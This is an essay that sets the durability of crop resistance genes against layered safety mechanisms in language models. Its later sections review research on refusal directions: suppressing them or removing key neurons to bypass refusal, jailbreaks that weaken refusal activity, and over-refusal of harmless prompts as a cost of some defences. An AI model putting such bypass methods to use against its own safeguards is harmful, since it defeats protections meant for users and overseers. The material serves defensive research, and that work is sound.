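Blackleg is a fungal disease that infects the leaves of oilseed rape and later rots the base of the stem. The major gene *Rlm6*, which breeders transferred from brown mustard, gives very strong protection at first. In *Quantitative resistance increases the durability of qualitative resistance to Leptosphaeria maculans* (2010), Brun, Chevre and colleagues tested whether background resistance keeps the gene effective for longer. They used two varieties, each with and without *Rlm6*. Eurol has a susceptible background. Darmor's leaves are easily infected, but its adult stems have good quantitative resistance.

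*Quantitative resistance associated with a very efficient major gene*, an interim report by Brun, Besnard and colleagues, describes the layout. After a first year in a single field, the researchers ran four fields in Brittany, at least a kilometre apart, and grew all four kinds of plant in each. Every year they infected each field with two pieces of old stem per square metre, all from one kind of plant in that field's previous trial. One fungal population therefore had to survive year after year on Eurol with *Rlm6*, another on Darmor with *Rlm6*, and the other two on Eurol and Darmor without the gene.

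*Rlm6* had stopped working in Eurol by the third season but was still effective in Darmor after five years. The researchers continued the experiment, and *Quantitative resistance affects the speed of frequency increase but not the diversity* reports that virulent strains eventually multiplied on Darmor too. Pilet-Nayel and colleagues estimate that the fungus took eight years to overcome the gene in Darmor, compared with three in the susceptible Eurol. Even then, the disease on Darmor stayed mild, presumably because the plant's quantitative resistance still worked.

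About one isolate in six could already infect plants with *Rlm6* at the start, so a shortage of virulent strains does not explain the delay. Strains that could not infect these plants soon vanished from the samples on both *Rlm6* lines. But there was less fungus on Darmor with *Rlm6*, where Brun and colleagues had trouble finding fruiting bodies and collected only nine isolates in one autumn and seven in the next. When the experiment was continued, virulent strains from both backgrounds had the same kinds of genetic change. Darmor's background seems to have slowed the growth of the virulent population without the fungus needing a different mutation to infect the plants.

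The comparison of eight years with three is based on one fungal population for each kind of plant. *Rlm6* also failed within three seasons in a susceptible background in an earlier field experiment, so the shorter lifetime is fairly secure, although the interim report put the failure in the fourth year. The eight-year figure has no similar support from another experiment.

### Potato virus Y on pepper

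Experiments with plant viruses are much easier to repeat, because hundreds of seedlings fit in a climate-controlled room and an infection takes only weeks. Potato virus Y also infects peppers, and some peppers resist it through a major gene called *pvr2³*. This gene is an altered version of a gene for a plant protein that the virus needs to multiply. Like *mlo* and *Lr34*, it does not code for a receptor, but its resistance has been much less durable than theirs.

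Palloix, Ayme and Moury (2009), in *Durability of plant major resistance genes to pathogens depends on the genetic background*, compared *pvr2³* in a susceptible pepper line with *pvr2³* in Perennial, a variety that also has at least three QTL for partial resistance. They infected seedlings with a virus strain that *pvr2³* normally stops. The virus overcame the resistance in 23 per cent of the plants with the susceptible background and in none of the 471 Perennial plants. The Perennial result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, so breakdown was at least about 35 times rarer in that background. However, Perennial differs from the other line in many genes besides the three QTL, so the reduction can be attributed only to its background as a whole.

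In the 29 breakdowns the researchers analysed, a single amino acid change in one viral protein had defeated *pvr2³*. They found five such changes and made a version of the virus with each. Three of the five infected most Perennial plants at the first attempt, so a single mutation could be enough to infect seedlings of the better-protected variety too. Palloix and colleagues infer that these mutants were already present in small numbers in the virus that failed on Perennial, but Perennial's genetic background kept them from taking over.

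They then ran an experiment in conditions closer to a farm's. In two insect-proof tunnels they planted 200 peppers with *pvr2³* and the three QTL, along with a few plants infected with either the original strain or one of the single mutants, and released aphids to spread the virus. After 18 weeks only four of the 200 plants were infected. All four carried the single mutant with a second mutation added, the same one in both tunnels. The next year the researchers started new epidemics from one of these four infections, and the virus spread through most of the crop.

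| Virus at the start | Plants | Plants infected |
|---|---|---|
| Original strain | *pvr2³* in a susceptible background | 76 of 332 |
| Original strain | Perennial | 0 of 471 |
| Single mutant | Perennial seedlings, infected by hand | 78 per cent |
| Original strain and single mutant | *pvr2³* with three QTL, infected by aphids | 4 of 200 |
| Virus from one of those four plants | *pvr2³* with three QTL, infected by aphids | 75 and 87 per cent |

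The virus that caused the second year's epidemics also produced worse symptoms than a laboratory version with the same two mutations, so it had probably gained others elsewhere in its genome. It is unlikely to have acquired all of them at once. It overcame the combination of *pvr2³* and quantitative resistance because it had first met *pvr2³* alone. Palloix and colleagues warn breeders that releasing the gene in an otherwise susceptible variety helps the virus adapt to better-protected ones. The theory predicts that pathogens overcome pyramids in the same stepwise way.

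The second and last rows of the table also give opposite impressions of the same kind of defence. A tester who used only the original strain would have called the defence unbreakable. If AI safeguards behave similarly, tests in which every attacker starts from scratch will overstate how well a combination of safeguards holds up, especially if one of them was previously in public use on its own. This is an inference from pepper plants, but it suggests giving testers a method that already defeats one of the safeguards.

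### How a background protects a major gene

A follow-up study, *Farther, slower, stronger*, tested three explanations for the protection. The plant's genetic background might reduce how much the virus multiplies, and therefore how many mutants arise. It might raise the number of mutations the virus needs, or make a successful mutant slower to displace the ordinary virus within the plant. The experiments supported all three, but the first explained a large part of the variation in how often the gene broke down.

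In *Quantitative trait loci from the host genetic background modulate the durability*, genetic differences accounted for 87 per cent of the variation between pepper lines in how often the virus overcame *pvr2³*, so breeders could select for a protective background. *Role of the Genetic Background in Resistance to Plant Viruses* reports that the most protective version of any background gene came from the susceptible parent of the cross, which breeders might miss if they searched only resistant varieties. Moving a major gene into a new variety can therefore make the gene's resistance last longer or fail sooner, and the variety's own level of resistance may not predict which.

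Chance inside the plant also matters. Very few virus particles manage to start each new infection or to colonise each new leaf, so a useful mutant may disappear simply because it was not among them. Biologists call this genetic drift and measure it with the effective population size, Nₑ, the number of individuals that pass on their genes. Whether chance or selection decides a mutant's fate depends on

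Nₑ × |s|

where s is the mutant's advantage or disadvantage. If a mutant has a 2 per cent advantage and Nₑ is 5, the product is 0.1, and the mutant does hardly better than one with no advantage. If Nₑ is 1,000, the product is 20 and selection usually prevails.

Tamisier, Fabre and colleagues (2024), in *Within-plant genetic drift to control virus adaptation to host resistance genes*, tested this with six pepper lines that all carried *pvr2³* but differed in how much drift they imposed on the virus. They started 64 separate virus populations, each with one mutation that already helped against the gene, and moved them to fresh plants every month for seven months. Nine populations died out, 16 multiplied significantly better than at the start, and 39 showed no clear improvement. The virus ended up multiplying well under weak drift, however badly it had started, but stayed close to its starting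 level under strong drift.

Resistance held up best when drift was strong and the virus initially multiplied poorly, but even then the virus sometimes adapted. In one pepper line, six of the eight virus populations died out and the other two adapted. With only one or two populations, as in most field experiments, the researchers could easily have seen only extinction or only adaptation.

There is less evidence from animals that attack plants, but it is similar. Potato cyst nematodes are tiny worms that feed on potato roots. One potato QTL with a large effect makes the nematode populations mostly male, so few females can produce eggs. Pilet-Nayel and colleagues report that nematodes overcame this QTL after eight years of selection in the laboratory, and that the speed depended on the genetic background breeders had put it in. Genetic background also affected how long two major genes in pepper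 lasted against a different group of nematodes. Background resistance has therefore been found to make major genes last longer against a fungus, a virus and nematodes, though only in a handful of crops.

### Partial resistance on its own

The oilseed rape experiment included Darmor without *Rlm6*, and Brun and colleagues saw no significant change in its quantitative resistance over five years. That is encouraging, but a slow decline is easy to miss in a field trial, and results from pepper are less favourable.

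*Virus adaptation to quantitative plant resistance* describes an experiment in which potato virus Y adapted to a pepper line until the line's quantitative resistance broke down. The line carries the same three QTL as the peppers in the tunnels but lacks *pvr2³*. *The replicative fitness and virulence of potato virus Y evolve differently* (Jayet, Tamisier and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took eight monthly passages and happened in all ten virus populations, whose ability to multiply in the plant rose about 12-fold. So QTL that help to protect a major gene can fail within months when they are the only defence.

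The adapted virus did worse than before on a susceptible pepper variety, so in this case adaptation involved the kind of tradeoff that the rust simulations assumed. This tradeoff may explain why the virus did not visibly adapt when the researchers alternated it between the resistant line and the susceptible variety. Farmers who grow both kinds of pepper might therefore preserve the resistance for longer.

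Jayet and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with 56 virus populations, nine monthly passages and five pepper lines without *pvr2³*. On the line whose resistance had failed completely in the earlier test, only five of 16 populations multiplied better by the end. Their gains were two- to threefold, and two of the five fell just short of statistical significance. The virus did not multiply significantly better on any of the other four lines. The researchers suggest that different starting strains or growing conditions might explain why the same line's resistance broke down in one experiment and eroded only mildly in the other.

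The five lines also differed in how much the virus harmed them. On one line, five of 16 virus populations came to stunt the plants more, although they multiplied no faster. On another, two of eight became milder. Adaptation was strongest on the line that had initially limited the amount of virus most, as expected if stronger partial resistance gives a larger advantage to a mutant that overcomes it.

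Pilet-Nayel and colleagues conclude that fungi can also erode partial resistance, citing experiments in which a maize fungus and wheat leaf rust adapted after researchers passed them repeatedly through partially resistant plants. This may happen less often than the published studies suggest. Jayet and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Cowger and Brown that lists 21 studies in which quantitative resistance selected for more harmful pathogens, but they note that experiments in which nothing changed are less likely to be published.

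Very few experiments have tested the durability of several QTL combined without a major gene. Most of those above tested one strong resistance backed by weaker ones. In AI, this is closer to a model with one strong refusal mechanism and some weaker support than to one whose safety is spread across many small mechanisms. The experiments give good reason to think that weaker support makes the strong mechanism last longer, but much less evidence on whether many small mechanisms would outlast one large one.

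### Adaptation in banana plantations

Banana plants stay in the ground for years, so a pathogen can live on the same plants for a long time. In the 1990s and 2000s, growers in Cuba and the Dominican Republic planted large areas with new varieties with quantitative resistance to black leaf streak, a fungal disease. After more than five years, the resistance seemed to be weakening. Dumartinet, Abadie and colleagues (2019), in *Pattern of local adaptation to quantitative host resistance in a major pathogen*, investigated whether the fungus had adapted or whether something else, such as the weather, was the cause.

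The plantations had in effect already bred the fungus, so the researchers collected it from pairs of plantations 2 to 8 kilometres apart, one with a resistant variety and one with a susceptible variety. They grew 215 isolates on pieces of leaf under identical laboratory conditions and measured the diseased area. In both countries the fungus showed a pattern of local adaptation, which means that isolates did better on the kind of plant they came from than their performance elsewhere would predict. Genetic markers differed little between the fungal populations within each country, which makes separate ancestry a less likely explanation for the pattern.

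The isolates from resistant varieties did no better or worse than the others on Cavendish, the most widely grown group of bananas. Their adaptation was therefore fairly specific, and a grower might regain some protection by switching to a variety with different resistance genes. But adaptation did not visibly weaken the fungus on Cavendish, whereas it did weaken the pepper virus on its susceptible host. If that is typical, planting Cavendish nearby would do little to hold back the adapted strains.

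### Getting round a resistance without defeating it

The rust simulations did not let the fungus compensate for resistance to one of its traits by improving another. *Quantitative resistance can lead to evolutionary changes in traits not targeted* (van den Berg, Lannou and colleagues, 2014) considers a wheat QTL that reduces how many spores leaf rust produces per square millimetre of diseased leaf. The fungus could restore its total spore output by making each diseased patch larger.

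In greenhouse measurements of 12 rust isolates on five wheat varieties, larger patches produced more spores. Isolates with large patches on one variety also tended to have them on most of the others, so a strain that evolved larger patches on resistant wheat would probably have them on susceptible wheat too. Van den Berg and colleagues then modelled a fungus that could not overcome the resistance QTL but could change the size of its patches. In the model, the fungus evolved to cause more disease on both resistant and susceptible wheat.

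This study modelled the fungus instead of breeding it, so it shows that this outcome is possible but not how often it occurs. It also reveals a weakness in the usual test of resistance, which compares a resistant variety with a susceptible one. In the model, the QTL kept reducing spore production per square millimetre, so the resistant wheat could still look better in that comparison while the disease became worse on both varieties.

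## Experiments on language models: one safety mechanism or many

Plant pathologists mostly infer how a resistance works from crosses and from the pathogens that survive it. Researchers can record every number a language model computes while answering a request, change some of those numbers, and run the request again. This lets them test quite directly whether a safety property depends on one mechanism or several. Nearly all of these experiments are about refusal, which is easy to measure because a model either declines a request or answers it.

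### Finding a direction and changing it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, its activity at a given token is a list of numbers, often several thousand, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. For example, if French and English prompts produce points in different regions, the line from the average English point to the average French point is an internal direction for language. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

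A direction can track a behaviour without influencing it, so the next step is to change the activity along the direction and see whether the behaviour changes. Strengthening the activity tests whether the direction is enough to cause the behaviour, and suppressing it tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. If the model has a spare mechanism, strengthening the activity can produce the behaviour even though suppressing it doesn't remove the behaviour, much as a wheat variety with two working R genes stays resistant after losing one.

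Careful experiments also try random directions, because almost any disturbance can alter what a model does. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested whether training three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models against sycophancy (going along with the user) would also strengthen refusal. The training reduced sycophancy but did not consistently improve refusal, and random directions sometimes improved refusal as much or more. Without that comparison, some of the gains in refusal would have looked like evidence that the two behaviours share a mechanism.

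### One direction or several

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, that changing activity along one direction could switch refusal on or off in 13 open chat models. By that account, refusal resembles resistance from a single major gene. In 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that could each mediate refusal, which sounds more like quantitative resistance.

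Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, suggest how both findings can be right. They collected 11 categories of request that models decline. Some were dangerous, such as requests for help with a crime. Others were too vague to answer, asked for something the model could not do, or treated it as human. One category was harmless questions that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each category, they looked for a direction in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

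In Google's Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles. Random directions in such a large space would have a similarity close to zero, so the categories had much in common but were not the same. Directions for safety refusals were also more similar to one another than to directions for vague or impossible requests.

Joad and colleagues then strengthened each direction in turn and gave the model 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each kind. In Gemma, strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 per cent of the harmless ones. The directions all acted as a single control over how likely the model was to refuse any prompt, but they changed the wording of its refusals in different ways. One direction produced moral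 objections, another short expressions of confusion, and another reminders that the model is not human.

This agreement comes partly from the design, since the researchers looked for strengths that made the model refuse at least 90 per cent of harmful prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts rose in parallel whichever direction they used, which is more informative. The other two models behaved similarly, although the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in them.

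Suppressing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in the non-safety categories, so those refusals must depend partly on something else. Another measurement in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this collapse. On a pooled set of prompts, suppressing the safety direction reversed only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals, depending on the model, while suppressing one direction drawn from all 11 categories reversed 70 to 87 per cent. Both measurements suggest a large shared component with smaller parts specific to each category, but they differ on how much of the shared component the safety direction captures.

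To see what the directions had in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's activity into many simpler features. A small core of features appeared in every category, and many others appeared in only one or a few. Each direction was a different mixture of features that included the shared core.

Models evidently do not learn a separate refusal mechanism for each language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the same harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English. A direction they found using English prompts also controlled refusal in the other languages, and directions found using German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked in much the same way.

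Yet the unmodified models were much safer in some languages than in others. Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4 per cent of harmful prompts in English and 57 per cent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to how well the models recognise harm, because the models' activity often separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. Refusal therefore seems to take at least two steps, recognising that a request is harmful and then acting on that recognition. Unlike a weakness in recognition, which affects one language, a weakness in the later step affects them all.

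Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can't suppress a direction directly, because that requires access to the model's internal activity, but some prompts can have a similar effect. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured activity along the main refusal direction while models processed six kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get past a model's refusals). All six reduced that activity, by as much as 83 per cent, which suggests that very different prompts exploit the same weakness.

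### Many contributors and one final step

A model can have many features that notice something wrong with a request and still be fragile, if they all influence the answer through one later step. Suppose a model has n independent detectors, any one of which is enough to make it refuse. An attack slips past each detector with probability p, and it defeats the final step with probability q. The chance that the attack succeeds is

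q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

With p at 10 per cent and q at 1 per cent, the attack succeeds 10.9 per cent of the time against one detector, 2 per cent against two, 1.1 per cent against three and 1 per cent against ten. Adding more detectors cannot lower the rate below 1 per cent. An attacker would do better to work on the final step, as the fungus on oilseed rape defeats both *Rlm1* and *LepR3* by deleting one gene.

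Counting the components that contribute to refusal is therefore a poor way to measure how robust it is. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, for example, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse by three methods: imitating sample answers, imitating answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and learning to prefer one answer over another. They then measured how much individual components contributed to refusal.

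In Gemma 2 9B, plain imitation and preference training both produced refusals that drew fairly evenly on all the components tested. But of 2,000 harmful prompts disguised to get past refusals, 44 per cent succeeded against the model trained by imitation and 3 per cent against the model trained on preferences. Preference training used a somewhat different and smaller set of prompts, so the training method may not explain the whole difference, but an even spread across components did not guarantee robustness.

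Both models also refused about a third of harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous. The version trained on reasoning relied more unevenly on its components. It refused fewer than 1 per cent of those prompts, but also failed to refuse 39 per cent of the disguised harmful ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods met all their goals: to spread refusal over many components, preserve general ability, and keep behaviour correctable by small, targeted changes.

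The number of safety mechanisms found also depends on the unit being counted. Nguyen and colleagues cite three studies. One traced safety in Meta's Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Another attributed over 90 per cent of the effect to 5 per cent of neurons, and a third found that one neuron was enough to bypass refusal. These results do not necessarily conflict, because many components may take part in a behaviour even though one of them can block it.

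A count of safety mechanisms can also be too low. According to Joad and colleagues, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. Breeders face the same difficulty when one resistance gene masks the effects of others. In both cases, the reliable way to detect hidden mechanisms is to disable the main one and measure how much refusal or resistance remains.

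### Why refusal becomes concentrated

Developers do not usually intend refusal to depend on one direction. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) argues that ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A trained model tends to refuse immediately or not at all, so if its answer already begins by complying, it often continues. The paper proposes training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal.

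The opening words of refusals may also explain the single direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In training, each example pushes the model's activity towards the token it should have produced. If almost every sample refusal begins with "I'm sorry", the pushes at the start of the answer go in nearly the same direction, whatever the request.

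Labunets measures how widely a set of such changes is spread by its stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation. For the opening tokens themselves, it is

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common opening)

The stable rank is 1.25 if 80 per cent of the refusals begin with the same token, and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. When the model processed 60 harmful prompts, the stable rank of its refusal activity was about 1 to 3, so the refusal mechanism varied far less than the prompts did.

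To test the explanation, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy learned between one and 16 different ways to open a refusal, and Labunets compared the copies when each refused about 60 per cent of the time. In copies with more openings, the activity was spread more widely, and suppressing the main direction removed fewer refusals. Every copy was trained on the same questions, so the difference came from the openings.

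The test used one small model and suppressed only one direction at a time. Suppressing several might undo the benefit, and Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence. But the result is encouraging because it suggests that the concentration comes partly from repetitive training data, which developers can change. Abu Shairah and colleagues (2025) tried a related idea called extended refusal, in which the model learns to give longer answers, explaining the problem before it declines.

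### Practising with the main mechanism disabled

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained models to refuse even when their usual refusal mechanism was not fully available. Their method, DeepRefusal, finds the main refusal direction and suppresses it at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. Training also includes answers with harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues had proposed.

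The researchers tested the two parts of the method separately on Llama 3 8B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model answered when its reply already had a harmful opening and when the researchers suppressed its refusal direction.

| Training | Harmful opening | Refusal direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| With harmful openings | 3.0 | 77.7 |
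| With random suppression | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| With both | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each part solved one problem almost completely and did little or nothing for the other. A developer who had tested only harmful openings would have judged the second version excellent, although it still depended heavily on a single direction. The third version no longer depended on that direction but did depend on how the answer began. A model can therefore have either weakness, shallow refusal or concentrated refusal, without the other.

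The combined method also helped against attacks that were not part of the training. When the researchers disguised harmful requests as programming tasks, Llama 3 8B answered 87 per cent of them before DeepRefusal and 0.2 per cent afterwards. The benefit was much smaller for Mistral 7B, where the same attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time before and 74 per cent afterwards.

Llama 2 7B failed in a different way. After training, suppressing the original refusal direction no longer produced any harmful answers. But when the researchers found a new refusal direction in the trained model and suppressed it, the model answered 37 per cent of harmful requests. Training had partly moved the weak point but not removed it. Any test of a distributed defence therefore has to search for the weak point again after training.

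An independent test was also less favourable. Coalson and Hong used two methods to find the direction in a Llama 3 8B model trained with DeepRefusal. When they suppressed the direction, the model gave harmful answers to 16 per cent of requests with one method and 38 per cent with the other. The two papers used different prompts and different automated judges, which may explain some of the gap between their results. Even 38 per cent is much lower than the 93 per cent for the model without DeepRefusal training.

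The protection makes models refuse more harmless requests. In one series of tests, Llama 3 8B wrongly refused 20 per cent of prompts chosen to provoke such mistakes when training never suppressed the direction. This rose to about 29 per cent when training suppressed it at the rate Xie, Zhang and colleagues chose, and to about 50 per cent when training suppressed it everywhere. A model can reach very low attack success rates by refusing too much, so those rates mean little without the number of wrongly refused requests.

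### Building independent mechanisms

DeepRefusal works with one direction throughout training, whereas Coalson and Hong look for a new one in each round. They find a direction that the model relies on to refuse, suppress it, and train the model until it refuses without it. They then find the next direction and suppress both while the model learns a third way to refuse, continuing this process for ten rounds. A breeder who wanted strong background resistance might do something similar by selecting plants in fields where virulent strains had already defeated the major gene.

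The most informative experiment compares this method with a slight variation that suppresses only the newest direction in each round, so the model can go back to using the earlier ones. On Llama 3 8B, both versions ended with five directions that could each trigger a noticeable number of refusals when strengthened, so they were equally redundant by that count.

Coalson and Hong then suppressed the directions cumulatively. With all ten suppressed, the model trained by the full method answered 1 per cent of harmful requests, and the variation answered 97 per cent. The variation had several directions that could cause refusal, but none that could still do so once the others were suppressed. This is the clearest evidence so far that the directions' independence matters more than their number, since both models started from the same model and had nearly the same training.

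It is less clear what the more robust model relies on. The last five directions were almost inactive on ordinary harmful prompts, and the model still refused with all ten suppressed, so something the researchers had not identified must have been producing the refusals. Coalson and Hong suggest a mechanism that is not a direction. When they searched the trained model again, they found a direction whose suppression led to harmful answers 17 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training, so the model still had a partial weak point.

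The jailbreak prompts weakened all five active directions together. One attack weakened each of them by 10 to 15 per cent. Two others weakened the first two by more than half and the remaining three by 25 to 45 per cent. The mechanisms were therefore only partly independent from an attacker's point of view, and the model kept refusing because enough activity remained. A stronger attack of the same kind might weaken them all further. This is the danger described in the theory of many weak signals, where an adversary shifts the signals together.

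Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and six kinds of jailbreak, the method reduced the attacks' average success rate from 28 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The models still answered 88.5 per cent of harmless test prompts, more than with any of the four rival defences. The best rival, latent adversarial training, trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity without deliberately creating separate mechanisms. It let through 2.1 per cent of attacks, and the difference from 1.6 could be chance. Deliberately separate mechanisms have therefore shown only a small advantage over the best alternative against attacks that use only prompts.

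Results from the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, support this more directly. Attacks succeeded a fifth as often with the full method as with the variation that suppressed only the newest direction. Averages also hide large failures. On Gemma 2 9B, an attack that scrambles word order still succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time after the training, down from 82 per cent before it.

### Spreading refusal over more neurons

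Another method is to spread refusal across a model's neurons, the small units whose outputs make up its internal activity. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) identify the neurons that contribute most to refusal and keep them switched off during further training. They also switch off some of the remaining neurons at random, so that refusal does not come to depend on a new small group.

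The improvement looks large on Qwen2.5 7B. When the researchers removed the most important refusal neurons from the original model, it answered 279 of 313 harmful prompts. After the new training, the same kind of removal led to only 9 harmful answers, and the model's scores on general tests hardly changed. Refusal also survived two successive rounds in which the researchers identified the neurons afresh and removed them.

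However, most of that improvement may have come from the extra safety training. Training with no neurons switched off, or with only one of the two kinds of switching off, left between 21 and 38 harmful answers. Forcing the model to spread its refusals therefore helped, but it accounts for only a small part of the drop from 279 to 9.

The same models also provide a test of the shared final step. With the refusal direction suppressed, the original Qwen2.5 7B answered 299 of the 313 prompts, and the newly trained version still answered 289. The new training had spread refusal over many neurons, but those neurons apparently still acted through one direction. Xie, Shi and colleagues describe the result as competitive with other defences. This is true but makes the result sound somewhat better than it is, because every defence they tested on this model failed on at least 289 prompts.

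In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, suppressing the direction led to 133 harmful answers before the new training and 17 afterwards. A method that spreads the contributors can therefore also protect the final step in some models. Nobody has explained why it did so in this model and not in Qwen2.5 7B, so a developer would have to test every new model.

### Leaving out the knowledge

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the information, and anyone who gets past the refusal can obtain it. Removing dangerous material from the training data instead leaves less for an attacker to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares models trained with and without such material.

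The baseline model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text. Other versions used filters of different strengths, some in the main phase of training and others also in the shorter phase that followed. This design lets researchers compare the effect of filtering with that of safeguards added afterwards, which is difficult with commercial models because they differ in many other ways.

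After the main training, several versions also received latent adversarial training, circuit breaking, or both. Circuit breaking disrupts the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the version most resistant to tampering (altering the model to undo its protection) combined strong filtering in both phases with both additional safeguards.

This combination is closer to a good pyramid than ten refusal directions are, because its parts work in different ways. Suppressing refusal does not give the model knowledge it never had, and supplying that knowledge does not by itself stop the model from refusing. But retraining the model on dangerous material with compliant answers could make the parts fail together, by supplying the knowledge and weakening the refusals.

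Filtering can also be a single point of failure. If the filter misses one type of document, the model may learn that material no matter how many other documents the filter removes. A user who already has a document that was filtered out can put it in the prompt. Filtering also doesn't work for every safety property. Developers can leave out instructions for a weapon, but they cannot make a model honest by removing every example of lying, because the model also needs to recognise lies.

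### Bigger models, other behaviours and longer attacks

The attempts to spread refusal all used open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may have more spare capacity for backup mechanisms, and Joad and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their results would hold at 70 billion parameters or more. Coalson and Hong also did not test models trained to reason at length before answering, and they warn that such models may refuse through mechanisms that a search for directions would miss.

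Refusal is also an unusually simple property. It usually depends on one decision near the start of an answer, which may be why a single direction can control so much of it. Staying honest over a long conversation, or staying within instructions during a task with hundreds of steps, involves many decisions in different situations. These properties might be more distributed than refusal, or they might depend on one general disposition that is as easy to disturb as refusal is. The sycophancy experiments on Qwen3.5 give little reason to assume that findings about one property will apply to another.

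The attacks were short compared with the experiments on crops. Coalson and Hong adapted three of their six attacks to each defended model, and one of the three generates new prompts by keeping and recombining the most successful ones. But they ran the attacks separately against a fixed model and did not build new runs on the successes of earlier ones. In the pepper experiments, by contrast, the second year's epidemics began with virus that had survived the first.

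A comparable test for AI would use two versions of a model that differ mainly in how many independent refusal mechanisms they have. Attackers would target both versions over many rounds, reusing the attacks that worked. After each round, researchers would record how often attacks succeeded and how often each version refused harmless requests. If the crop pattern holds, the version with one mechanism should fail abruptly once somebody finds the right attack, while the version with several should weaken in smaller steps. The existing experiments measure how much protection is left after a particular attack, so they cannot show whether protection fails abruptly or gradually.

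## Farm records of single resistance genes

The attacks on language models lasted a few rounds at most. Crop pathogens have attacked some resistance genes for decades, over millions of hectares, and each epidemic has started from the survivors of the last. Variety lists, seed sales and disease surveys leave little doubt that protection from a single gene can fail abruptly, but they give much weaker evidence about why some genes fail within a few years and others last.

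### The boom-and-bust cycle

McDonald and Linde describe the usual history of a major gene as a cycle of boom and bust. During the boom, a new gene keeps a variety free of disease, so farmers plant the variety over a large area and breeders cross it with others. The larger the area, the greater the advantage of any pathogen strain that can infect plants with the gene. The bust comes when such a strain appears and multiplies until the gene no longer protects the crop. The strain may be a new mutant, a new combination of existing mutations, or an arrival from another region. The best-documented cases are the rusts and powdery mildews of cereals.

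The seed market encourages the boom. The plant pathologist James Brown explains in *Achievements in breeding cereals with durable disease resistance in Northwest Europe* (2021) that European rules let any company breed from a rival's variety, so a useful gene can spread quickly through the industry. A strong major gene also gives a new variety a high rating for disease resistance, which helps it sell in its first years. Most breeders in the region are therefore willing to use such genes, although they expect them to fail. When a gene fails, a company may lose its investment in several related varieties at once, and farmers have to pay for extra fungicide or accept a smaller harvest.

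### Thirty years of protection from Yr15

The wheat gene *Yr15* gave both seedlings and adult plants nearly complete protection against yellow rust for over three decades, an unusually long time. It came from wild emmer, a relative of wheat. Breeders moved it into bread wheat in the late 1980s and have used it widely since the late 1990s, according to Davis, Chia and colleagues in *First Large-Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust* (2025).

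Few resistance genes have had a better test record than *Yr15*. It resisted genetically diverse isolates from a worldwide collection of more than 3,000, according to *Major winter wheat yellow rust resistance gene fails* (2025), from Britain's Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB). Aarhus University's *Yr15-virulence in Yellow Rust Confirmed in Continental Europe* (2025) reports that the Global Rust Reference Center in Denmark had received thousands of samples from more than 50 countries, and only one, from 2002, could overcome the gene. So the fungus could defeat *Yr15* more than 20 years before it did so on a large scale. Perhaps the 2002 strain died out by chance, or too few fields had the gene for the mutation to be much of an advantage.

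By 2025 such fields were common. The crop research organisation Niab estimated that varieties with *Yr15* made up 58.7 per cent of certified wheat seed in the UK. Niab's *Winter wheat yellow rust in spring 2025* (2025) attributes almost half of that to three varieties, KWS Dawsum, Champion and LG Typhoon. The true share of seed with *Yr15* may have been higher, because Niab had not tested varieties that accounted for another 30 per cent of seed.

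Only about a third of the varieties on AHDB's Recommended List, its annual guide for growers, seem to have carried the gene. Farmers preferred those varieties, so they made up more than half of the seed market. Ten varieties cover three-quarters of the national wheat area, according to Farmers Weekly's *Yellow rust resistance blamed on dominant wheat varieties* (2026).

The rough calculation used earlier for the spread of a virulent strain shows how much this matters. Suppose spores land at random and fields differ only in whether they carry *Yr15*. If 58.7 per cent of fields carry it, an ordinary strain can infect the other 41.3 per cent, and a virulent strain can infect them all. The virulent strain's advantage per generation is

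1 / 0.413 = 2.4

With that advantage, it grows from one in 100,000 to half the population in about 13 generations. If only a tenth of fields carried the gene, the advantage would be 1.1 and the same growth would take about 109 generations.

### How the failure came to light

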